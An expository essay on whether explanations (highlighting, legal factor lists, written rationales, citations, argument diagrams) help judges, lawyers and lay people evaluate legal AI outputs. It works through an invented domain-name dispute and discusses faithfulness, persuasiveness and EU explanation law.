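# Do explanations help people evaluate the outputs of legal AI?

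## Legal decision support and the kinds of explanation it gives

Legal decision support is software that does part of a legal task and leaves a person to decide what to do with the result. It may predict the outcome of a pending case for a judge, summarize a long contract for a lawyer, or answer a tenant's question about an eviction notice. The recommendation is the result without any reasons attached, and the evaluator is the person who has to accept, correct or reject it. Evaluators range from senior judges to people who have never read a statute.

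Many of these systems also explain their recommendations. Some highlight the passages of the file that counted most, some write out reasons, and some cite authorities or diagram the arguments. Designers hope that explanations will help evaluators accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones more often, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Whether explanations have this effect is a disputed empirical question, partly because people who ask for "an explanation" often want different things.

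### The tasks and the people who check them

Much of the research concerns outcome prediction, in which a model predicts the likely result of a case from its facts. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, lists models for the European Court of Human Rights, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, French and UK courts, and disputes over internet domain names. He describes litigants and adjudicators as having corresponding tasks. A claimant has to find a legal claim that would get what they want, assert the facts it needs and learn the procedure, while the adjudicating body has to identify the claim, draw out the facts and tell the claimant the procedure. Both then want to know whether the asserted facts would suffice if true, and how likely the claim is to succeed. A lawyer can check a prediction against the eventual ruling, but a judge has to make that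 ruling and so can only assess whether the law supports the predicted result.

A related task is choosing the provision, in which the system names the article or section that governs the facts. The two tasks can overlap. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Medvedeva and colleagues that predicted which of nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, if any, the court would find violated, with an average accuracy of 75 percent. The person evaluating the system's choice of provision is usually a judge or a lawyer, who can at least read the provision and compare it with the facts.

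Lawyers, and sometimes arbitrators, do most of the document review and summary. Pawar and colleagues' system DRAssist uses large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to turn a dispute file into a list of agreed facts, points of disagreement, demands and arguments. In one file, an owner insured a vehicle on 19 December 2002. The owner says it was stolen on 23 December, but the insurer says it was stolen on the 18th, before it was insured. A summary that got either date wrong could reverse that party's position, and one that left out an argument would give the evaluator no sign that anything was missing. The evaluator can check the summary fully only by going back to the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

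In legal question answering, the evaluator is often a member of the public. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey how judges, lawyers and lay people use these models, and consider lay users especially at risk. Lay users often describe their problem vaguely, lack the training to verify the answer, and may rely on it without asking anyone else. Lawyers who use the same models for research face invented citations and answers from the wrong jurisdiction, but they know how to look up a case.

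### A domain-name dispute

Domain-name disputes are a convenient example because the law is short. The *UDRP Policy* of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, requires the complainant to prove three things: that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights, that the holder of the name has no rights or legitimate interests in it, and that the holder registered it and is using it in bad faith. A panel of one or three experts decides from written submissions, without a hearing. If the complaint succeeds, the panel can cancel the name or order its transfer to the complainant. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) has handled more than 80,000 of these cases.

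Soh (2024), in *Discovering Significant Topics from Legal Decisions with Selective Inference*, collected 22,653 WIPO decisions from 1999 to 2016 and found that complainants had won 88.83 percent of them. A program that always predicted a win for the complainant would have been right almost nine times in ten. High accuracy therefore means little here, and a human check is mostly useful for the remaining eleven percent of cases.

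This case and its numbers are invented. Tavelin, a lamp maker, has held a registered trademark in its name since 2012. In 2014 a man named Orre registered the .com name "tavelinlamps", and the site now contains only paid links to rival lamp shops. Tavelin files a complaint, and Orre does not answer. To show that Orre knew of the company, Tavelin attaches an old letter from him. Behind the letter is a price list with a handwritten date of 2009, on which Orre offers second-hand lamps as "Tavelin Lamps". A single panelist has to decide the case. A model that has processed the file gives "transfer" a probability of 0.93.

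Confusing similarity is easy to assess here, because WIPO describes the test as a fairly simple comparison of the mark with the domain name, and a name that contains the whole mark will normally meet it. The price list makes the case harder. Soh mentions a real complaint by Hugo Boss over two domain names, which failed because the other side was a Hong Kong watch seller whose use of the name BOSS dated from the 1970s and predated the fashion company's own mark. If Orre's price list is genuine, Tavelin may lose for a similar reason, which would make "transfer" the wrong answer.

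### What each kind of explanation would show

Highlighting marks the passages of the input that a scoring method rates as important to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews the main methods. The simplest to follow is deletion, which removes a word or passage, runs the model again, and records how much the output changes. If removing the sentence "The Respondent did not submit a response" lowers the probability of transfer from 0.93 to 0.41, the sentence scores 0.52 and the interface shades it dark. If removing the passage on paid links lowers the probability only to 0.91, that passage scores 0.02 and stays nearly white. Other methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation, average a word's contribution over many combinations of words, or fit a simple model that imitates the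 complex one around this single case (LIME is the best-known example). Still others use attention weights, the numbers that set how much the model draws on each word as it processes the rest. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting et al., 2020) used attention weights for highlighting. Different methods can shade different passages of the same file for the same prediction. Some versions score pairs of words or phrases, and in the Tavelin file such a method might join the trademark in one paragraph to the domain name in another.

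A list of legal factors shows which features of the case the system found, in terms a lawyer would use. For the Tavelin file, the list might read: domain name contains the entire trademark, yes; site shows paid links to competitors, yes; respondent traded under the name before the trademark existed, no. The last entry is probably an error, and a panelist who has seen the price list can spot it. Branting describes a two-stage design that produces such lists. The first stage predicts factual features from the text of the case, 46 of them in the domain-name system that he and his colleagues built, and the second predicts the outcome from those features. Developers don't have to mark up every decision by hand to get training data. They can annotate the findings in a sample of decisions and copy the labels to passages of similar meaning in the rest. Because the second stage works from the features,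 the list is part of the computation rather than a commentary added afterward. The list does not show how the first stage got from the text to "no".

A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary language. For "transfer", it could say that the domain name contains the whole of Tavelin's trademark, that Orre has shown no right to the name, and that he uses it only to earn money from links to competitors, which points to bad faith. Sun distinguishes models that predict first and then generate an explanation from the input and the answer, models that generate the explanation first and predict from it, and models that learn to generate both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, resembles the explanation-first order, though researchers introduced it to improve answers, not to explain them. When the answer comes first, the model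 generates reasons to fit "transfer", and nothing in that procedure ties those reasons to whatever produced the answer.

Citations point the evaluator to something outside the explanation, such as the paragraph of the Policy that lists the three elements, the WIPO guidance on names that contain a whole mark, or an annex to the complaint. A system can search a collection of documents first and give the results to the language model along with the question, or the model can write citations from what it learned in training. Citations to cases that don't exist tend to come from the second method. A citation lets the evaluator check one step without trusting the model, but only if they open the source and read it. In Tavelin's case, a citation to the WIPO guidance would be accurate but wouldn't help with the price list.

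An argument diagram shows claims as boxes and attacks between them as arrows. One box holds "Orre has no legitimate interest in the name, because the site only carries paid links". A second, "Orre sold lamps under this name in 2009", attacks it. A third, "the date on the price list is handwritten and nobody has confirmed it", attacks the second. A claim stands if every claim that attacks it falls. Nothing attacks the doubt about the date, so it stands, the claim of earlier sales falls, and the complainant's claim stands. If the panelist thinks the price list is genuine, they can remove the doubt and see the result reverse. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) recommends such structures because they are close to how lawyers reason and readers can contest them. It also names their complexity as a major concern, because the system has to construct the arguments and analyse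 conflicting material, which is much more work than finding a matching rule or a similar case.

### Faithful, plausible, persuasive, justified

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on, and plausible if a competent reader finds its reasons convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object that researchers often conflate the two, and they call for separate tests. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the computation it describes. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties plausibility to the user's own understanding of how the model works, but it agrees that neither property implies the other.

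The written explanation for Tavelin is plausible but not faithful. It goes through the three elements in order, and a trademark lawyer would find little to object to in what it says. But the deletion scores show that removing the passage on paid links hardly changes the prediction. The explanation does not mention Orre's silence, yet removing the sentence about it flips the prediction to "complaint denied", even though every fact about the name and the site stays the same.

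The explanation "Transfer, because the procedural history records no response" is faithful, or nearly so, but not plausible. The complainant has to prove three elements, and the respondent's silence is not one of them, so no panelist could give that sentence as the whole reasoning for a decision. Real decisions do contain signals of this kind. Soh removed the panels' reasoning and orders from his decision texts and looked for topics in the rest that correlated with winning or losing. A stock sentence about the panel's declaration of impartiality correlated with wins for the complainant, and he could not explain why. Mentions of "reverse domain name hijacking", the accusation that the complainant is abusing the procedure, correlated with losses. The cases he inspected suggest that this is because the phrase appears when a respondent actively defends the claim, which most respondents don't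 do. Soh presents these only as correlations, and he built his method to discover patterns, not to advise panels. Still, a predictor trained on the same texts could pick up the same signals, and Branting criticizes outcome predictors in general for relying on word frequencies, metadata and other features unrelated to the merits.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge might see a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Three practising Indian advocates scored explanations from *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains appeal judgments, for clarity, linking and usefulness. Such scores bear on plausibility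 and practical value but give no information about faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training language models on human ratings of answers may favour plausible explanations at the expense of faithful ones.

Persuasiveness is a separate property from plausibility, though some writers use the words as synonyms. An explanation is persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept the output, whether or not the output is right. Plausibility concerns only what a reader thinks of the reasons, so a panelist could find the Tavelin explanation plausible and still check the annexes. Another might skim it, see three tidy points and a citation, and sign. If "transfer" is the wrong recommendation, the second panelist's acceptance of it is overreliance.

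A justification gives the reasons a decision is legally correct, as distinct from the causes that produced it. Soh points out that human judges also write their decisions to justify the outcome, after they have seen the facts, and that even the section on the facts may favour the result. The written explanation for Tavelin might serve as a draft justification if somebody dealt with the price list. It would be a justification for the panelist's order, regardless of what happened inside the model. Branting notes that adjudicators must justify each decision whether or not a tool helped them reach it.

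### Judging one output and auditing a system

The panelist in Tavelin's case has one output to judge. They need something that leads them to the price list and helps them weigh it. Even an unfaithful explanation could do that if it happened to cite the right annex.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are unfaithful, meaning they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, but still help users. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find highlighted words more sensible than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the right answers more and make better decisions.

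That highlighting would be worthless to an auditor at the organisation that runs the disputes, who would check thousands of outputs for errors and improper grounds. The auditor would want to know, for instance, whether the model answers "transfer" whenever the respondent is silent. A single file can't show this, because "transfer" may well be the right answer in that file. Plausible written explanations would make the pattern harder to detect, since each would recite the three elements and leave out the respondent's silence.

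Such an auditor might also find associations like those in Soh's data. One topic in his analysis, made up of words such as "Qatar", "Emirates" and "Dubai", was associated with losses for the complainant. The five cases most strongly tied to it did involve complainants from the region. All five had lost, but for different reasons, and Soh leaves open whether the region has any proper connection with the result. A predictor that had learned to give complaints containing those words a lower chance of success would be using an improper ground, and it could do so for years while each recommendation looked defensible on its own. The panelist's identity raises a similar problem. When Soh left out the text of the decisions, 49 of 510 panelists had a statistically significant association with the outcome; when he added the topics that gave the best fit, 8 did. The differences between panelists therefore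 seem to come largely from the cases they got, but a model given the panelist's name and little other information could still rely on it. Branting observes that a firm preparing for litigation may want to know how results are associated with particular judges or law firms, because this has strategic value. A litigant without a lawyer, or a panel that has to give reasons, needs an explanation based on the merits.

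## The view that explanations let people check legal outputs

The panelist in the Tavelin dispute could ignore the model's recommendation of "transfer" and decide the case from the file. That would catch a wrong recommendation, but it would take as long as deciding without the model. Supporters of explanations think the panelist can get most of that protection in less time by checking the model's reasons. They also argue that Orre, who would lose his domain name, can't object to the decision properly unless he knows its grounds. Both arguments are older than AI, and courts already accept versions of them for human decisions.

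### Checking a step instead of deciding the case

Suppose the panelist needs 90 minutes to read the Tavelin file and decide it from scratch. An explanation gives four steps and cites an annex for each. Reading the explanation takes 5 minutes and checking each step against its annex takes another 5, so the whole check takes 25 minutes. (These numbers are invented.) In general, if deciding from scratch takes time D, reading the explanation takes r, and checking each of n steps takes c, then checking is faster whenever r + nc is less than D.

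This view probably holds in many legal cases, because decision-makers spend much of their time finding things, such as the relevant annex or a precedent with similar facts. Once someone has pointed to the trademark certificate, confirming that it dates from 2012 takes very little time.

A panelist must check the support for all three elements of the Policy before ordering a transfer, but can deny a complaint if any one of them fails. If a model recommends denial because the respondent traded under the name first, a panelist who confirms that fact and agrees that it defeats the complaint doesn't need to check the other elements. An explanation that names the failed element would therefore save the most work on denials, which are a small minority of WIPO's cases.

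The argument requires that the evaluator can check a step without trusting the model. A panelist can check "Annex 4 shows a registration in 2012" by opening the annex, but checking "the overall circumstances suggest bad faith" would require redoing the whole assessment. The argument also requires that the explanation include the step that contains the mistake. If the explanation leaves out Orre's price list, all four steps can be correct and the recommendation still wrong.

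A supporter could reply that the explanation does no harm, since a bare recommendation also leaves out the price list. This is true if the panelist reads the file just as carefully either way, but not if they check the four annexes instead of reading the file, which was the source of the saving. Only experiments can show whether explanations help people catch more wrong answers.

### Grounds that a person can contest

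The second argument is that explanations let people affected by a decision detect and challenge errors in it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) asked when American law requires people to explain their decisions, and what an AI system would have to provide to meet the same standard. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. A judge who rules on a motion to grant a hearing usually needs to say little or nothing, and nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. One justification for shielding juries is that public scrutiny could push them toward popular but legally wrong verdicts. AI systems aren't subject to that pressure, so the group sees no need to shield them in the same way.

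Across these examples, they find that society tends to demand an explanation when all three of these conditions hold: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, knowing that it was wrong would be of some use, and there is some reason to suspect an error. These conditions are matters of degree, so less suspicion is needed when the injury is serious and a court could put it right. Orre's case would easily meet the first two, since he stands to lose the name and the Policy leaves him free to take the dispute to court. A decision that ignored his price list would give him reason to suspect an error.

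An explanation should then let an observer work out how much a particular input affected the result. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The second question is probably the most useful to Orre. If he learns that the model found no earlier sales, and that earlier sales would have changed the result, he knows to look for a dated invoice, which a probability of 0.93 would not tell him.

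They also propose a way to test the answer. The model takes an input x and produces a prediction ŷ. A separate explanation system produces a rule that people can read, which gives its own prediction ỹ for x. The explanation is faithful around this case if ỹ and ŷ agree on x and on slight variations of x. For example, the rule "transfer, because the site carries only paid links" implies that the complaint would fail without the links. But removing the passage on paid links hardly changed the probability, so the model would still recommend transfer and the rule fails the test. This test doesn't require seeing inside the model, which is why the group thinks companies could provide explanations without giving up trade secrets.

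People can also use statistics or mathematical guarantees to hold a system to account. Statistics over many cases can reveal a bias, but they can't establish whether the system was wrong about Orre. A mathematical guarantee works only when somebody can formalize the whole problem, and "legitimate interest" seems hard to formalize. The group considers explanation best suited to problems like this, where the objectives are not fully specified and the inputs may be wrong.

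Requiring explanations also has drawbacks. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but would see fewer patients. A duty to explain could also lead designers to reject a more accurate system because people can't follow it, or lead an official to choose a worse decision because it is easier to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a fairly modest rule, that AI systems should provide explanations wherever the law would require a human to do so. Designers have to plan for this in advance, because a person can usually give reasons after a decision, even if they are inaccurate, but no one can reconstruct how a system reached its output if its inputs and intermediate steps have been deleted.

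### Explanations built from legal factors

Researchers in AI and law were building systems that gave reasons of this kind decades before large language models. They based these systems on how common-law lawyers argue about precedents. Kevin Ashley's HYPO, from the 1980s, dealt with trade-secret disputes, and Vincent Aleven's CATO, from the 1990s, taught law students to argue such cases. CATO describes a case by its factors, which are fact patterns that strengthen or weaken one side's position. For example, it helps the owner of a secret to have taken security measures, but not to have revealed the secret in negotiations, which favours the other side. CATO had 26 factors, grouped under five broader issues. HYPO used a graded version of the same idea.

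The explanation comes from comparing the factors of the new case with those of decided cases. The table adds two invented precedents, Corvane and Melk, to the Tavelin dispute.

| Factor | Side it favours | Tavelin | Corvane (transferred) | Melk (denied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name contains the whole trademark | Complainant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Site shows paid links to competitors | Complainant | Yes | Yes | No |
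| Respondent traded under the name first | Respondent | Disputed | No | Yes |

If Orre did not trade under the name first, Tavelin's case shares two factors with Corvane, the whole trademark and the paid links, but only the whole trademark with Melk. Corvane is then the closer precedent, and it favours a transfer. If Orre did trade first, the case shares the same two factors with Corvane, but it also shares two with Melk, the whole trademark and the earlier trade. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so each side has a precedent to cite.

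HYPO could lay out the resulting argument in three moves. Tavelin cites Corvane. Orre answers that the respondent in Corvane had no earlier trade, and cites Melk. Tavelin replies that the site in Melk had no paid links. A panelist can follow each move and see that much depends on a handwritten date on a price list.

This is close to the ideal of those who support explanations, because every step is in terms that lawyers already use and can dispute. However, somebody had to read every case and enter its facts by hand. For that reason, Branting considers the early systems that combined rules with cases impractical, though impressive at explaining. Models that learn from raw text removed this work, but they also removed the legal concepts that made the explanations useful.

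### The two-stage model on the Tavelin file

Branting's two-stage model, which predicts factual features first and then the outcome from them, is an attempt to get both. The wider architecture he proposes adds explicit legal rules, which break a claim into smaller requirements. A claim for US veterans' benefits, for example, requires military service, a service-related injury, a current disability and a causal link between the injury and the disability. When the rules reach a term that no further rule defines, such as "confusingly similar", the system relies on the factual features instead. The domain-name system that Branting and his colleagues built covered only the two stages, with a separate model for each feature.

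On the Tavelin file, the first stage might give these invented probabilities: 0.99 that the name contains the whole trademark, 0.96 that the site shows paid links to competitors, 0.97 that Orre registered the name after the trademark existed, and 0.08 that he traded under the name before then. The system treats anything above 0.5 as a "yes". The second stage applies the Policy:

transfer = confusingly similar AND no legitimate interest AND bad faith

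The domain name contains the whole trademark, which establishes similarity. The paid links establish that Orre has no legitimate interest, since there was no earlier trade to outweigh them. The links and the later registration together establish bad faith. All three elements are met, so the output is "transfer".

The panelist opens the annex, accepts the price list as genuine, and changes "traded under the name before" to "yes". If earlier trade counts as a legitimate interest under the rules, the second element fails and the output changes to "deny". The panelist can make this correction by checking one document, without having to judge how a neural network processes text. A model that went straight from the text to 0.93 would have no entry to correct.

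The same structure helps a claimant before the case begins. Branting argues that useful explanations are usually contrastive, meaning they explain why the result differs from what the person expected. A complainant whose claim falls short wants to know what is missing. The system could report that the complaint alleges no recognized form of similarity, such as the name containing the trademark or consisting of the trademark plus a term of disparagement. It could then illustrate each feature with passages from earlier cases where that feature was clearly present or absent. He prefers this to post-hoc methods such as LIME, which he thinks could mislead people about the real basis of a decision and so raise a due process problem.

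He also acknowledges that the research literature is "woefully deficient" in studies of what litigants without lawyers need, and says those needs are known only from anecdote. His argument for the design therefore rests mainly on how well it fits legal reasoning. The argument is strong on that point, but it doesn't establish that anyone makes better decisions with the system.

A critic can also object that the design only moves the opaque part to an earlier stage. The logic of the second stage is easy to follow, but its premises come from 46 text classifiers whose workings are opaque. If one of them misses the price list, the rules produce the wrong outcome even though each step is valid, and the clear derivation may make the panelist less suspicious.

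Explanations help partly because the panelist can compare the features with the file, which they can't do with a model's internal numbers. But this works much better for a "yes" than for a "no". When the system finds paid links, the interface can display the passage, which takes seconds to check. If it finds no earlier trade, there is no passage to display, so the panelist has to look through everything that might contradict the "no", and this takes up most of the time the explanation saved. The error involving Orre's price list is of this kind.

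There are reasons to expect such errors. Complainants won about 91 percent of the cases in the system's training data, so features that favour respondents are probably rare there. The labels are also approximate, because the team behind the domain-name system annotated 25 decisions by hand and used a program to copy the labels to sentences of similar meaning in about 16,000 others. The program's measure often rates a sentence and its negation as similar, so the team had to record separately whether each finding was positive or negative. The list also can't include a fact that none of the 46 features covers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the relevant terms in litigation often emerge only after the dispute has begun, and a system can't produce explanations in new terms without more training data.

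Supporters' best reply is probably to return to the contestability argument. The panelist would have to search the whole file for evidence of earlier trade, but Orre knows whether he sold lamps in 2009. If he sees a list that marks earlier trade as "no", he can easily correct it. So the affected person may easily find the errors that are hardest for the evaluator to find. But this requires the affected person to take part, and most respondents in domain-name cases never defend the claim.

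### What European law requires

The European Union has written both arguments into law. Its AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, point 8, these include systems that courts, or others acting on their behalf, use to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a set of facts, as well as systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution. Point 8 doesn't cover a research tool that only a law firm uses, even if the tool does much the same thing.

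Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 86 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

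These duties start at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 86, so that article has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113* of the amended Act. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

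The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is older and narrower. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by legislation, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a panelist really decides the Tavelin case, Article 22 would normally not apply. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from agentliability-eu, notes that Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions with a human in the loop.

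In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing more, and the dispute over enforcement went to the Court of Justice.

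The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is very close to the second question on Doshi-Velez and colleagues' list. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much CK may see.

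The judgment requires an explanation to be what this field calls faithful and understandable. The Court reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them. The Court based this argument on the purpose of the GDPR and cited no evidence that people who receive such explanations contest wrong decisions more successfully. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act rest on a similar assumption that evaluators with the right information will interpret an output correctly and reject it when they should. Article 14 does mention the risk of overreliance, but people who know about this risk can still rely too much on an output.

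CK's case also shows that noticing an inaccurate explanation can depend on luck. She had reason to doubt the agency's information because it suggested she had good credit, but the operator had refused her a €10 contract. If the agency had sent an equally inaccurate account that matched the refusal, she would not have had that reason to doubt it.

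## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

Sceptics think that most evaluators, unlike CK, have nothing to alert them to an inaccurate explanation. In their view an explanation usually makes a recommendation look safer to accept without showing whether it is right. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers select or train many explanations to satisfy readers.
2. Readers can't see how the model works, so they can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.
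3. In a contestable case, a model can produce a fluent legal rationale for either side.
4. So an explanation makes people likelier to accept a recommendation whether it is right or wrong.

### Explanations made to satisfy readers

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the reader. Herman uses "persuasive" to describe how people design an explanation, not its effect on acceptance. For example, if a researcher cuts a 40-level decision tree that imitates a model down to its top 10 levels, the shorter tree is easier to follow but describes the model less accurately.

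Herman accepts such trades if researchers know what they are giving up, but worries that they will lose track. Users tend to trust explanations that match their expectations, so those explanations score well in user studies. Journals publish the methods with the best scores, and other researchers copy them. One remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the formula that the explanation method minimizes, as a penalty:

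C × Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))²

Here y_user(xᵢ) is the prediction the user expects in case i, and ŷ_expl(xᵢ) is the prediction that follows from the explanation. C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far users trust their own judgment over the explanation. When C is 0, the penalty disappears and the explanation only has to match the model. As C rises, the penalty increasingly favors explanations that agree with the user, even where the model doesn't. Ordinary user testing may have much the same effect, but with a C that nobody has chosen or measured.

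Training can also favour explanations that convince the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns mainly to be plausible. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) describes how researchers in image recognition score explanations by comparing the highlighted region with a box that a person drew around the object. If a model recognized boats by the water around them, a false highlight on the hull would score better than a faithful one on the water.

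This step is an empirical claim about how developers work. A survey could refute it by showing that they mostly choose explanation methods by using tests without human ratings or human-written examples. The step is more convincing for written explanations than for deletion scores, which come from rerunning the model.

### Explainable judgment prediction

In *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, Medvedeva (2025) makes a related complaint about systems that explain their predictions of court decisions. Some do this by highlighting sentences in the facts of the case. But those facts often come from the judgment itself, so nobody has them before the decision, and Medvedeva calls the results explanations of "non-predictions".

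Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers and found only 12 that used data suitable for predicting a decision. A judge writes the facts in a judgment after hearing both sides, keeps those that matter under the chosen legal rules, and may fit them to the result. Highlights from such a text will often look like good legal reasons because the judge put them there to support the outcome.

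Other systems generate legal reasoning. One method prompts a language model to argue by syllogism, from a rule and facts to a conclusion. For the Tavelin dispute, a simplified version might be: a holder with no legitimate interest who registers and uses a confusingly similar name in bad faith loses it; Orre is such a holder; so Orre loses the name. The logic is valid, but the whole dispute is about whether Orre is such a holder. Medvedeva objects that legal reasoning also requires interpreting statutes and weighing competing considerations, and that a syllogism can look rigorous without doing either.

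Researchers often score these generated steps by how many words they share with a reference text. A rationale that dropped the word "not" from a crucial sentence would score almost as well. Medvedeva concludes that the outputs risk being "persuasive but legally empty". The criticism of the scoring seems right, and it doesn't depend on any experiment with users. She also warns that these explanations could lead lawyers to trust models they shouldn't, but this is a prediction about behaviour, and she offers no experiment to support it.

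### What the reader can't see

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known case against explaining opaque models. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, a judge has no way of knowing whether the present case is in the other 10 percent.

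Even if an explanation matched every prediction, it might not be faithful, because it could reach those predictions from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a score that used them but not race could produce the same pattern. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica's model couldn't settle the question. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

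Branting warns that methods such as LIME may mislead people about the basis of a decision, though he doesn't test this claim. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, add that the same decision can have more than one post-hoc explanation. If one explanation attributes an adverse decision to the missing invoice and another attributes it to the paid links, Orre doesn't know which to fix. Babic and Cohen call the methods "insincere-by-design", since an explanation produced afterwards may not give the reasons that led to the output.

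A simplified explanation necessarily departs from the model somewhere, but whether readers can notice where is partly an empirical question. Researchers could take models whose workings they know, alter half of the explanations, and ask readers without access to the models to pick out the altered ones. If readers did much better than chance, that would refute the claim that they cannot notice such departures. Measuring how unfaithful explanations are in practice requires separate tests on the models themselves.

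### A rationale for either side

Rudin shows two highlighted versions of a photograph of a husky. One marks a neural network's evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky, the other its evidence for a transverse flute, and they look almost identical. The highlights show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Rudin objects to researchers who show only the highlight for the correct label, because their readers don't learn that the highlight for a wrong label would look almost the same.

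That example comes from image recognition, and written legal reasons for opposite outcomes can't be identical. The legal version of the claim rests more on ordinary experience of litigation, where lawyers on both sides write competent briefs about the same facts. In the Tavelin dispute, a model could support a transfer on the grounds that the name contains the whole trademark, the site earns money from links to competitors, and the only evidence of earlier trade is a price list with an unconfirmed handwritten date. It could support a denial on the grounds that the complainant has to prove all three elements, and its own annex contains a price list from 2009, three years before the trademark, on which the respondent offers lamps under the same name. Both rationales cite real documents, and a panelist who saw only the one attached to the model's answer might well find it sound.

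The claim fails in easy cases. If Orre had admitted in an email that he chose the name to exploit Tavelin's reputation, a rationale for denial would have to omit the email or misdescribe it. To test the claim on harder cases, researchers could take decided disputes, have a model write a rationale for each possible outcome, and show each lawyer one rationale without revealing the result. If lawyers reliably found the rationale for the correct outcome more convincing, the claim would be false, and a convincing rationale would be some evidence that the recommendation was right.

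### From convincing reasons to wrong decisions

How much evidence it would be depends on a ratio:

odds of being right after reading = odds before × P(convincing if right) / P(convincing if wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is right in 89 of 100 files, so the odds that an answer is right are about 8 to 1. If it gives a convincing rationale for 95 percent of its right answers and 38 percent of its wrong ones, right answers are 2.5 times as likely as wrong ones to come with a convincing rationale, and seeing one raises the odds to about 20 to 1. If it gives a convincing rationale for 95 percent of both, the odds stay at about 8 to 1 for a panelist who is convinced.

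The sceptics' first three claims suggest that the ratio is often close to 1. They don't show that explanations cause overreliance, because a panelist who knew this could disregard the rationale. To reach that conclusion, the sceptics also need a psychological claim, that people treat a convincing rationale as evidence even when it isn't. Showing that explanations are unfaithful isn't enough either. In the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagine, meaningless highlights help users because they look more sensible when the answer is right.

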